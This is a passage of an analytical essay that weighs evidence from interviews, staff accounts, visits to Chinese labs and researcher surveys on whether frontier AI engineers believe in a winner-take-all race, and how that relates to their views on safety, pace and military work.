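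The researchers also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them, and opinions were split. Participants worried that a vague limit would be hard to enforce, that a precise one might measure the wrong thing, and that one set too early could block useful work. A frontier-lab researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was complying. Anyone who wants a rule to work should care a lot about verification, whether or not they fear a rival's win, so this objection is weak evidence of who believes in winner-take-all.

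The former lab researcher who described the winner-take-all dynamic called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This single ambiguous remark is the closest the study comes to connecting the belief with a view on safety rules.

According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured measures to increase transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far labs have automated their research. In the results section, only five clearly preferred transparency to red lines, though several of them brought it up themselves. Both could be true, because a person can support both measures. Who reads the reports would also matter, since someone who expects a single winner could accept confidential reports to a government but object to publishing them where rivals can see them.

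### What staff write about their colleagues

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026, described the two companies differently. Calcalist quotes him as writing that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, by his account, understand the stakes and race anyway. If he is right, the argument that "it had better be us" is most common at the lab where staff are most worried.

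Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, partly confirmed this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Marks blamed commercial pressure as well as fear of "less responsible" competitors. Two people have now described the fear of careless rivals. But someone can have this fear without believing that the winner gets a lasting prize, and the same is true of the reasoning of Jasmine Sun's engineer.

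*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thinks the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future is in the double digits, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. But he feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic, even after counting Anthropic's part in intensifying the race.

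Carlsmith also supports the right kind of global ban on superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. A person can therefore join a frontier lab while supporting a coordinated slowdown and, in some circumstances, a unilateral one.

A reader asked Carlsmith what those circumstances would be, and quoted an answer to a similar question from Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments to regulate and other companies to stop, or they might laugh and "continue the race". In the earlier two-player example, a rival's choice is fixed, but Karnofsky asks whether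 his own choice could change it. He leaves room for a unilateral slowdown if others are likely to follow.

Carlsmith and Karnofsky are unusually willing to discuss these questions in public, so they may not be typical. Carlsmith thinks he worries more about AI escaping human control than the median person at Anthropic does.

### Dan Wang's account of San Francisco

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, moved from Yale to Stanford in 2025 and was bewildered by how people in Silicon Valley talked about AI. Wang (2025) says in *2025 letter* that their views made more sense once he learned the term "decisive strategic advantage". If such an advantage is within reach, it is reasonable to put almost everything into getting it, and it hardly matters if export controls push China to develop its own chips, because the contest will be over in years rather than decades.

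He thinks this way of reasoning makes people lose interest in everything else. At one party, someone told him not to worry about the future of manufacturing because AI would solve it. San Francisco was the only place where people insisted to him that Beijing wants Taiwan for its AI chips, although Beijing has wanted Taiwan for about seven decades.

Dan Wang doubts that the advantage would last. He argues that Chinese labs are close enough to follow an American lab to superintelligence, so the advantage would have to be decisive immediately. Like Drexel, he cites America's short-lived lead in nuclear weapons. In a Lowy Institute comment on the letter, Sam Roggeveen points out that the nuclear example can support either view. The Second World War would have ended very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second mattered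 much in the Cold War. A short lead in AI might likewise matter far more if the United States and China were already at war.

Dan Wang's letter is better evidence about San Francisco than about the labs, because he reports conversations and impressions without saying how many of the people he met build AI. But he likes the city and says he is rooting for it, so he isn't simply looking for things to mock.

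### Five ways the belief could spread

Together, these accounts suggest five ways that winner-take-all beliefs could become common in a lab:

1. Selection.
2. Cues from leaders.
3. Daily experience of fast progress.
4. Financial interest.
5. Agreement with peers.

Most of the evidence is about belief in very powerful AI or an intelligence explosion. An engineer can believe in both without expecting one lab to win permanently.

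Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs. Carlsmith fits this description, since he had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy investigating the claims that he or a colleague summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Dan Wang sees something similar across San Francisco, where newcomers know what to expect and those who don't fit in tend to leave after a few years.

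Coxon's resignation shows how selection could also affect views on racing. Each time someone leaves because they object to racing, the share of staff who accept it goes up, although nobody has changed their mind. However, researchers can't distinguish this from persuasion if they interview staff only once.

Accounts from two lab researchers suggest that leaders influence which subjects people feel free to discuss. One was impressed that leaders raise worries about automated AI research themselves and "encourage us to think about them". The other said that such discussions are "encouraged by the top", while academics fear that they could lose funding. These accounts are weaker evidence that leaders influence what people conclude. The researcher who praised the leaders' openness also criticised the "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI and expected gradual change. The leaders may also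 talk about these subjects because they hired people already interested in them.

Not all lab leaders encourage racing. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). According to Nolan, he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. If engineers mostly follow their leaders, support for a coordinated slowdown should have risen at OpenAI after that, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of engineers' views before and after.

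Daily experience may matter more than anything a leader says. One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what the systems were like two and four years ago, and remember that the arguments against further progress "just turned out to be false". Most of the current lab researchers they interviewed saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This difference could also arise if people who already expected such progress were more likely to join the labs, but the lab researchers may simply have better evidence.

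Still, an engineer who sees a competitor match their lab's best model within a few months also has first-hand evidence that leads don't last.

People have a financial reason to believe in a lasting prize, because such a prize would justify very high valuations. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu Song-chun, who heads an AGI institute in Beijing, argues that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise money. Fundraising may explain some of what founders say to investors, but it doesn't explain what engineers say to each other.

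The comments under Carlsmith's post contain a more useful discussion, in which a reader asked why someone who helps evaluate Claude would accept shares in the company that sells it. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that a decision like dropping out of the race could cost shareholders a lot of money. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. Another Anthropic employee said the value of their shares was only "a tiny tiny fraction" of what biases them, compared with things like their social environment and a stable, high-status job. A third person replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. That objection is fair, so employees' own reports can't settle how much their shares bias them.

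Some engineers may also have held winner-take-all beliefs before they owned any stock, since someone who expects one lab to capture most of the value of AI has a strong financial reason to join that lab. To test whether owning stock leads to the belief or follows from it, researchers could compare people in similar jobs who own very different amounts of stock.

Several people in the same discussion thought that agreement with colleagues was a bigger problem than money. Carlsmith expected Anthropic to be a "maybe-echo-chamber-y" environment and planned to keep talking to people with other views. Dan Wang calls the technology industry "herdlike" and thinks it values dissent less than finance does. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Gonzales (2026) reports that Coxon said colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

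A shared phrase shows that people talk to each other, but each could have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. Field and colleagues also found that participants generally said their coworkers held similar views, though people often overestimate how much others agree with them. Academics face social pressure too. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Peer pressure could therefore explain the doubt in universities as easily as the belief in labs.

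### What Chinese researchers say about their labs

Engineers at Chinese labs also build advanced models and watch them improve quickly, so their views help test whether that experience is enough to produce winner-take-all beliefs. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and "just want to use AI to make some money". When the professor writes about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, users either don't think it is possible or think it is years away.

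In spring 2026, a group of writers and researchers spent nine days visiting most of the major Chinese labs. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher on the trip, reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that far fewer researchers there than in America had opinions about the long-term social risks of AI, and that talk of geopolitical rivalry hadn't reached them at all. "Their role is to build the best model," he wrote. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, writes in *Mandate of AI* that AI people in China "simply don't think about the race at all".

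Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) seems to cover the same trip, and presents composite observations without saying which lab they came from. Since these writers sat in many of the same meetings, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had gone separately.

The visitors also disagree about why the researchers said so little. Lambert first attributed this to humility, then corrected his article to say that the researchers grew up in a system that discourages debate about how society should change. Afra Wang thinks engineers leave such questions to the Chinese state because it decides what AI is for. Many researchers also gave visitors the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself", a safe thing to tell Westerners who may write it down. An employee of one of the labs commented under Lambert's article that tribalism between Chinese labs is real, and that people may not have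 wanted to show it to a visitor.

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates remarks from a January 2026 summit in Beijing, where Chinese lab leaders talked readily about the race. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that very optimistic. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and said that Alibaba's team used most of its own just to meet delivery requirements. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was "quite high". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, had warned earlier in the day that the gap with America might be widening.

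These leaders think about who is ahead, but Lin and Yao both thought the lead could change hands within a few years. That is hard to reconcile with a strong winner-take-all belief.

Labs' positions in the race may explain part of the difference between the countries, since a lab has every reason to hope that leads last if it is ahead and that they don't if it is behind. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) makes a similar point about theories of AGI. Many American labs expect AI to improve itself by writing code and doing research, which favours whoever has the most chips. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to require robots that learn from the physical world, which would make better use of China's factories.

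Qian also warns against judging Chinese labs by whether they use American vocabulary. Some are automating AI research without calling it recursive self-improvement, so an intelligence explosion could begin in a lab where nobody talks about one. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

Believing less in a decisive race also doesn't seem to make Chinese labs keener on safety work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what people said at an AI conference in Shanghai that July. Chinese labs defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. They also generally treated safety as complying with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. Several people blamed American chip restrictions for leaving labs with too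 little computing power for testing. This may be true, but it is also a convenient argument for anyone who wants more chips. People were more enthusiastic about common rules, and several, without being asked, supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. But they doubted that the United States would keep its agreements.

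## Surveys on pace, safety and openness

Twenty-five interviews can show how some researchers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. Surveys can reach thousands of people. To test whether winner-take-all beliefs affect views on safety, a survey would need to ask the same people about both, so that anyone could check whether the answers are correlated.

No published survey of AI researchers appears to have done this, though several have included questions about pace or safety, and a few about something close to a race belief. The largest surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they predate much of the recent progress in AI.

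### How fast researchers wanted AI to develop

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, contains the most carefully worded question about pace. In October 2023, the researchers contacted people who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They paid participants, and 2,778 people (15% of those contacted) took part.

Survey respondents chose which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Five percent chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. In total, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one.

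Respondents also had to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". Nobody falls behind under this assumption, so even a firm believer in winner-take-all could choose "somewhat slower". Unless they ignored the assumption, the 39% who wanted faster progress had reasons other than fear of falling behind, such as wanting the benefits sooner or thinking the danger is small. The question measures support only for a coordinated slowdown in which nobody can cheat, not a unilateral one.

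*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey, which a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and analysed responses from 4,260 of them, or about 4%. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

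In the UCL survey, 40% of AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The question differs too much from those in the 2023 survey to show whether these researchers are more cautious. Someone who is happy with the current speed would probably oppose going "as quickly as possible". The UCL question also doesn't specify what rivals would do, so people might support speed because they want cures for diseases or because they imagine China carrying on while America stops.

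Severin Field, who later led the 25 interviews, asked about AGI specifically. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers from 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 who received the survey by email. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Field defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, and asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?"

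| Group | As fast as possible | Soon, but not as fast as possible | Eventually, but not soon | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |
| Academics | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Safety researchers | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |

The table is weak evidence that people in industry are in more of a hurry. The percentages fit 86 answers in total, 14 of them from industry, so the 36% is probably five people. If one of them had chosen differently, the figure would have been 29%. The safety researchers' row seems to cover eight people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship programme as Field.

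The word "we" in Field's question is also ambiguous. Respondents who take it to mean humanity are answering about a coordinated choice, while those who read it as the United States or their own company may be thinking about rivals.

None of these surveys included a question on whether a researcher's own lab or country should slow down while rivals carry on. The race models imply that winner-take-all beliefs should matter most on this question.

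### Support for safety research and openness

Researchers agreed much more about safety research, which Grace and colleagues defined as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Of the 1,329 people who answered, 70% wanted society to prioritise it more than it does now, up from 49% in the team's 2016 survey and 68% in its 2022 survey.

Baobao Zhang led a survey of researchers in 2019. Of 2,652 people who had published at two top conferences, 524 took part, or about 20%. Again, 68% wanted more priority for safety research. So most of the increase since 2016 seems to have happened by 2019, before ChatGPT and before the idea of a race for world dominance became prominent. Support then stayed level until 2023. We can't tell whether the later talk of a race changed anything, because the largest surveys ended just before or during its rise.

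Researchers can say that society should do more safety research without thinking it should come before other work. Grace and colleagues gave some participants a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of these participants, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

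In Field's survey, only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people in industry averaged 1.86, slightly lower than safety researchers, at 2.14. But people in industry agreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57, compared with 1.57 for safety researchers. An engineer can evidently approve of safety work while thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. Respondents might approve of safety work less if they had to choose between it and keeping up with a competitor, which the survey did not ask them to do.

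O'Donovan and colleagues describe one survey that did make respondents choose. Among 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% did the opposite. But 76% also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and it is easier to give up pursuing AGI directly if you doubt that current approaches will achieve it.

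There is less evidence about openness. In Zhang's survey, most researchers thought that institutions doing machine learning research should review it for potential harms before publication. Such review limits openness, but researchers may support it for reasons other than competition. For example, a researcher might want to withhold a method that helps criminals while sharing everything else with rival labs. None of the surveys here reports a question about sharing capability findings and safety findings with competitors, which would be needed to separate this motive from fear of a rival catching up.

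OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that America would lose the AI race without a right to train on copyrighted work. In the 2024 UCL survey, only 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, according to Tech Brew. The figure for the British public was 20%. Academics were more likely than the public to want companies to get explicit permission from creators.

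These people answered before OpenAI made its argument, and few of them can have worked there. Still, most people in the industry didn't hold the view that OpenAI later presented as essential to winning.

### What goes with wanting AI sooner

According to Field, one of the strongest correlations in the survey was between when people wanted AGI and how serious they thought the risks were. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who never wanted it averaged 1.8, although there were probably only six of them. Field's data show almost no relationship between when people wanted AGI and whether they thought it was too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.09, not statistically significant).

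The race models also predict that people who see less danger will want to go faster, so a future survey would need to measure perceived risk along with winner-take-all beliefs.

Grace and colleagues also asked about risk. The median participant gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% of participants gave at least 10%. The paper doesn't compare these estimates with participants' preferred pace in its main results.

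They do include a question about an intelligence explosion, one of the three grounds for expecting a single winner. It described an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median participant gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so in principle anyone could check whether people who expect an explosion prefer faster or slower progress. But each participant received only some of the questions, so far fewer than 2,778 may have answered both. It is also unclear which preference to predict, because someone who expects an explosion may want to get there first or may be terrified of it.

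The UCL survey has the closest published result to the one we want. Of the researchers surveyed, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. Tech Brew reports that those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. Jasmine Sun's engineer reasons similarly, starting from the belief that somebody is going to build AGI.

Tech Brew doesn't give the size of the difference. In a survey with 4,260 answers, a correlation of only 0.03 would be statistically significant but far too small to matter.

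A large difference would also be hard to interpret, because thinking AGI is inevitable isn't the same as expecting a single winner. The people who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and this optimism could explain both of their other views. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, lists differences between optimists and pessimists among its main findings.

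Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of researchers are optimists. Among the optimists, 70% think AGI is inevitable and 40% want to go as fast as possible. Among everyone else, the figures are 30% and 15%. Suppose also that within each group, thinking AGI is inevitable makes no difference to the speed people want. In the whole sample, about 33% of those who think AGI is inevitable would want maximum speed, compared with 23% of the others. This ten-point gap would come entirely from optimism. To rule this out, the UCL team would have to compare people who are equally optimistic but disagree about whether AGI is inevitable.

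The survey also included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The UCL team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. About 145 people (3.9%) named control of AI by a few dominant actors, and 3% named existential risk.

The 3.9% doesn't measure how many researchers hold winner-take-all beliefs, because someone who expects a single winner might worry more about something else, or not worry at all because they expect their own side to win. The researchers' example for this category is a few companies controlling computing power, data and software, which doesn't require anyone to win a race to AGI.

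People also express many more worries when someone suggests them. When Grace and colleagues gave respondents a list of scenarios, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This fear could contribute to a large value gap, but the question was about rulers in general and didn't mention China or an AI race.

Field's survey came closest to testing a race argument directly. Each participant rated nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One text was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. None of the texts changed people's views by a statistically significant amount.

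Despite this result, Aschenbrenner's argument about China may still persuade engineers. Only about a quarter of the participants read the excerpt, and the nine statements covered matters such as catastrophic risk, safety work and whether AI will have goals of its own. None of them was about rivals, so a reader could have come away convinced that America must win without changing any of their ratings.

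Participants could also write what they found most problematic about their text. One complained that the United States was copying Europe by restricting AI while "the enemy nations are already overtacking them". This is one person's comment, but it connects a race belief with opposition to regulation more directly than anything in the published statistics.

In the framing experiment, views on competing with China and views on cooperating with it were almost uncorrelated. This is the closest correlation with a published size, but the participants were members of the American public, and engineers may differ.

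### Who answered, and who didn't

These surveys provide little evidence about frontier labs. In the UCL survey, 77% of participants worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included government employees and everyone in industry. Field's survey included 18 people from industry. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who publish at academic venues, which left out many lab engineers who build and run large models without writing papers.

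People who answer surveys may also differ from people who don't. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored a survey invitation from Grace and colleagues. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such surveys may attract junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". She also objected that the team hadn't invited people from the leading conferences on AI ethics.

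Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and didn't find much. They said little about the subject in the invitation, and only about 10% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. This is decent evidence that worried people weren't heavily overrepresented. It is weaker evidence on whether people with strong views about China or competition were more likely to answer, because the team didn't ask about those views.

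The two largest surveys can also seem to disagree about how worried researchers are, but both results can be right. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for asking people to put probabilities on extinction, and argue that their own result of 3% corrects the field's focus on speculative risks. But someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as their biggest worry, perhaps because it is already happening.

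No survey of frontier-lab staff seems to have come out in 2026. A useful one wouldn't have to be very large, since about 190 people would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between two answers, and 85 would give them the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Getting honest answers may be harder than getting enough of them, because employees might worry about their employer seeing what they wrote.

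The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most up-to-date panel of experts. It regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people who have done very well in past forecasting tournaments). One recent round was about security and geopolitics, so it is the most likely to cover a race between countries. But the institute mostly asks panelists to predict what will happen, and a prediction about who will lead doesn't show whether the panelist thinks AI development should slow down.

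The forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) can still help show when a race would make sense. In this survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 has little reason to think that a three-month lead in 2026 will decide who rules the world, while lab staff who call the next year or two "crunch time" have much more reason to think so.

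The panel may be too slow to adjust its forecasts, however. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the next round, in which experts considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, while in the fast one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

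These figures can replace some of the made-up risks in the two-player example. Suppose the risk is 2% if both sides slow down, 10% if both race, and 7% if only one races. A player should then race whatever the rival does if the player's value gap is above about 0.16. The threshold before was 0.33. So someone could accept that a race makes a catastrophe five times as likely and still want to race because they moderately prefer their own side. This is only a rough guide, because the two scenarios differ in how powerful AI becomes as well as how quickly it develops.

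The same experts also see about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies, a group that includes the United States, will become authoritarian by 2040. This could narrow the value gap for Americans who want to beat China because it is authoritarian, since the United States might no longer be a democracy after winning.

### The American public and Chinese students

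Americans are less committed to winning the AI race than their politicians are. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In it, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not important at all. More people thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), and a third weren't sure.

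It is hard to guess from these results what engineers think. Men and people with degrees were more likely to consider American leadership very important, and most AI researchers are men with degrees. But only 26% of adults under 30 considered it very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center also found a gap between Republicans (54%) and Democrats (34%), so a survey of lab staff should probably ask about politics too. The published results don't include a question about slowing down, so they can't show whether the people who most want America to lead also oppose a pause.

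In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, about international cooperation and a pause in AI development. They recruited students through each university's private online forum and paid them a small amount, so there is no response rate. Of the students, 61% disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. But 35% supported pausing the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, while 43% opposed it. In American polls on similar questions, between 51% and 61% supported a pause.

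The two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least a few students must have believed both that safety requires cooperation with America and that a worldwide pause is a bad idea. Corvino and Li don't report how many did, or whether the answers to the two questions were correlated.

The students' opposition to a pause probably has little to do with a race. A worldwide pause would apply to America too, and these students weren't very afraid of AI. Eighty percent expected it to do more good than harm, and 64% didn't think it could threaten humanity.

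Corvino and Li warn that students may have given the answers they thought were acceptable. The survey was anonymous, but students had to provide their WeChat IDs to get paid. Support for cooperation with America also matches the Chinese government's position. Any political reason for students to hide their views on a pause is less obvious.

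## Surveys and letters on military work

An engineer who believes that America must stay ahead of China has a reason to help the American military use AI. In two surveys from 2020 and 2021, most participants had little objection to many military uses of AI. Yet Google staff protested against military contracts in 2018, 2024 and 2026, and OpenAI staff joined them in 2026. The surveys and letters were mostly about different uses of AI, so they conflict less than they seem to.

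### The CSET survey

Between March and May 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports on the 160 who answered (4%). The title quotes two participants, one giving a reason to work for the Pentagon and the other a reason not to.

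Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 39% were neutral and 24% were negative. In their own words, about 65% said the best reason to take such work was to do good, most often for their country. One mentioned "helping protect my country and its citizens". Some gave more than one reason, and 40% of participants mentioned research opportunities and funding. The most common reason to refuse, at 59%, was fear of causing harm.

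Participants also chose benefits from a list, most often interesting problems. Just under half chose civic duty, the only benefit without a statistically significant difference between people with positive and negative views. People who dislike Pentagon work may therefore feel as much duty to their country as anyone else, but only 17 people with negative views answered this question, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

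The survey included an experiment with 118 participants. Each read about one Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for and said whether they would work on it. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather to help with disasters in the United States, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Only about 20 people read each of these descriptions, so the percentages are uncertain, but people were clearly more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work.

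### The RAND survey

Edwards (2022) reports in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* that RAND, which often works for the Pentagon, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. They were employees of three large Silicon Valley companies, employees of defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments.

The researchers described possible military uses of AI and asked respondents how comfortable they were with each. A later CSET comparison of the two surveys reports that respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective uses and uses away from the battlefield, such as auditing payments, helping after natural disasters and intercepting unmanned weapons. Their comfort varied with how destructive the use was, how far it was from the battlefield and how closely people supervised the AI.

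About a third of the participants from the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to RAND's summary, reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. CSET reports that far more of RAND's participants, 71%, were uncomfortable with lethal force when nobody supervised the AI.

RAND asked respondents how comfortable they were with military uses of AI, while CSET asked whether they were willing to do the work. An engineer could be comfortable with the army using AI to plan deliveries and still not want to build the software.

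### Does fear of China make engineers more willing?

More than 75% of participants in each of the three groups RAND surveyed considered China and Russia serious threats to the United States. Nearly 90% thought military force would be justified to defend the country and its NATO allies from foreign aggression. So most of these engineers accepted at least a mild version of the national-security framing.

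Many participants in RAND's survey who saw China as a serious threat must also have objected to some military uses of AI. If at least 75% of all participants saw this threat and 71% were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force, at least 46% held both views. RAND's key findings don't include a correlation between the two. Since most participants saw a threat, this belief can't explain much of why some objected and others didn't.

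CSET has more direct evidence. Aiken and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to work on a Pentagon project. Of those who already felt positive, 40% (about 21 of 53) chose an increased threat from foreign adversaries, compared with 9% (three of 33) of those who felt negative. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant.

This suggests that warnings about foreign rivals mostly appeal to people who are already willing to work for the Pentagon. It doesn't show that fear of China makes people want to work there. The researchers asked what people thought would change their minds, and someone who already likes the Pentagon may find its arguments about threats more convincing. Among those with negative views, 45% said they would be more willing if the work was administrative or had no combat use, so a recruiter would probably do better to offer them different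 work than to talk about China.

Fear of a foreign threat isn't a winner-take-all belief, so neither survey can show how common that belief is among engineers.

No survey of AI engineers on military work seems to have come out since 2024. The closest is the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, which surveyed national-security professionals between April and July 2026. Of these, 72% put adversaries' misuse of AI among the top three threats to American national security. These respondents might buy or use military AI, whereas the letters came from people who build it.

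### From Project Maven to weaker rules

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war." Some walked out and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

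The protest changed what Google did, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the Pentagon's drone work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Some Microsoft staff also objected in 2018 to their company's bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, but Microsoft won the contract the following year.

In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, as TIME reported that August. They wanted Google to investigate whether armed forces were using DeepMind's technology, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent future military use. Staff told TIME they had received no meaningful response.

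By then, AI companies were relaxing their rules. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should lead. Companies usually make this argument to get something from a government, but Google used it to explain a change in its own rules.

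Companies also had more to gain from military work. In the last fiscal year, nine AI companies together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their Pentagon work, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon (officially the Department of War under the Trump administration) wanted Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

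Anthropic was otherwise keen to help. In Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei backed restrictions on chips to "ensure a democratic advantage" and supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He argued that a few uses could undermine democratic values, and that some were beyond what AI could do safely and reliably. He evidently thought that wanting democracies to win was consistent with limiting how a democracy could use AI.

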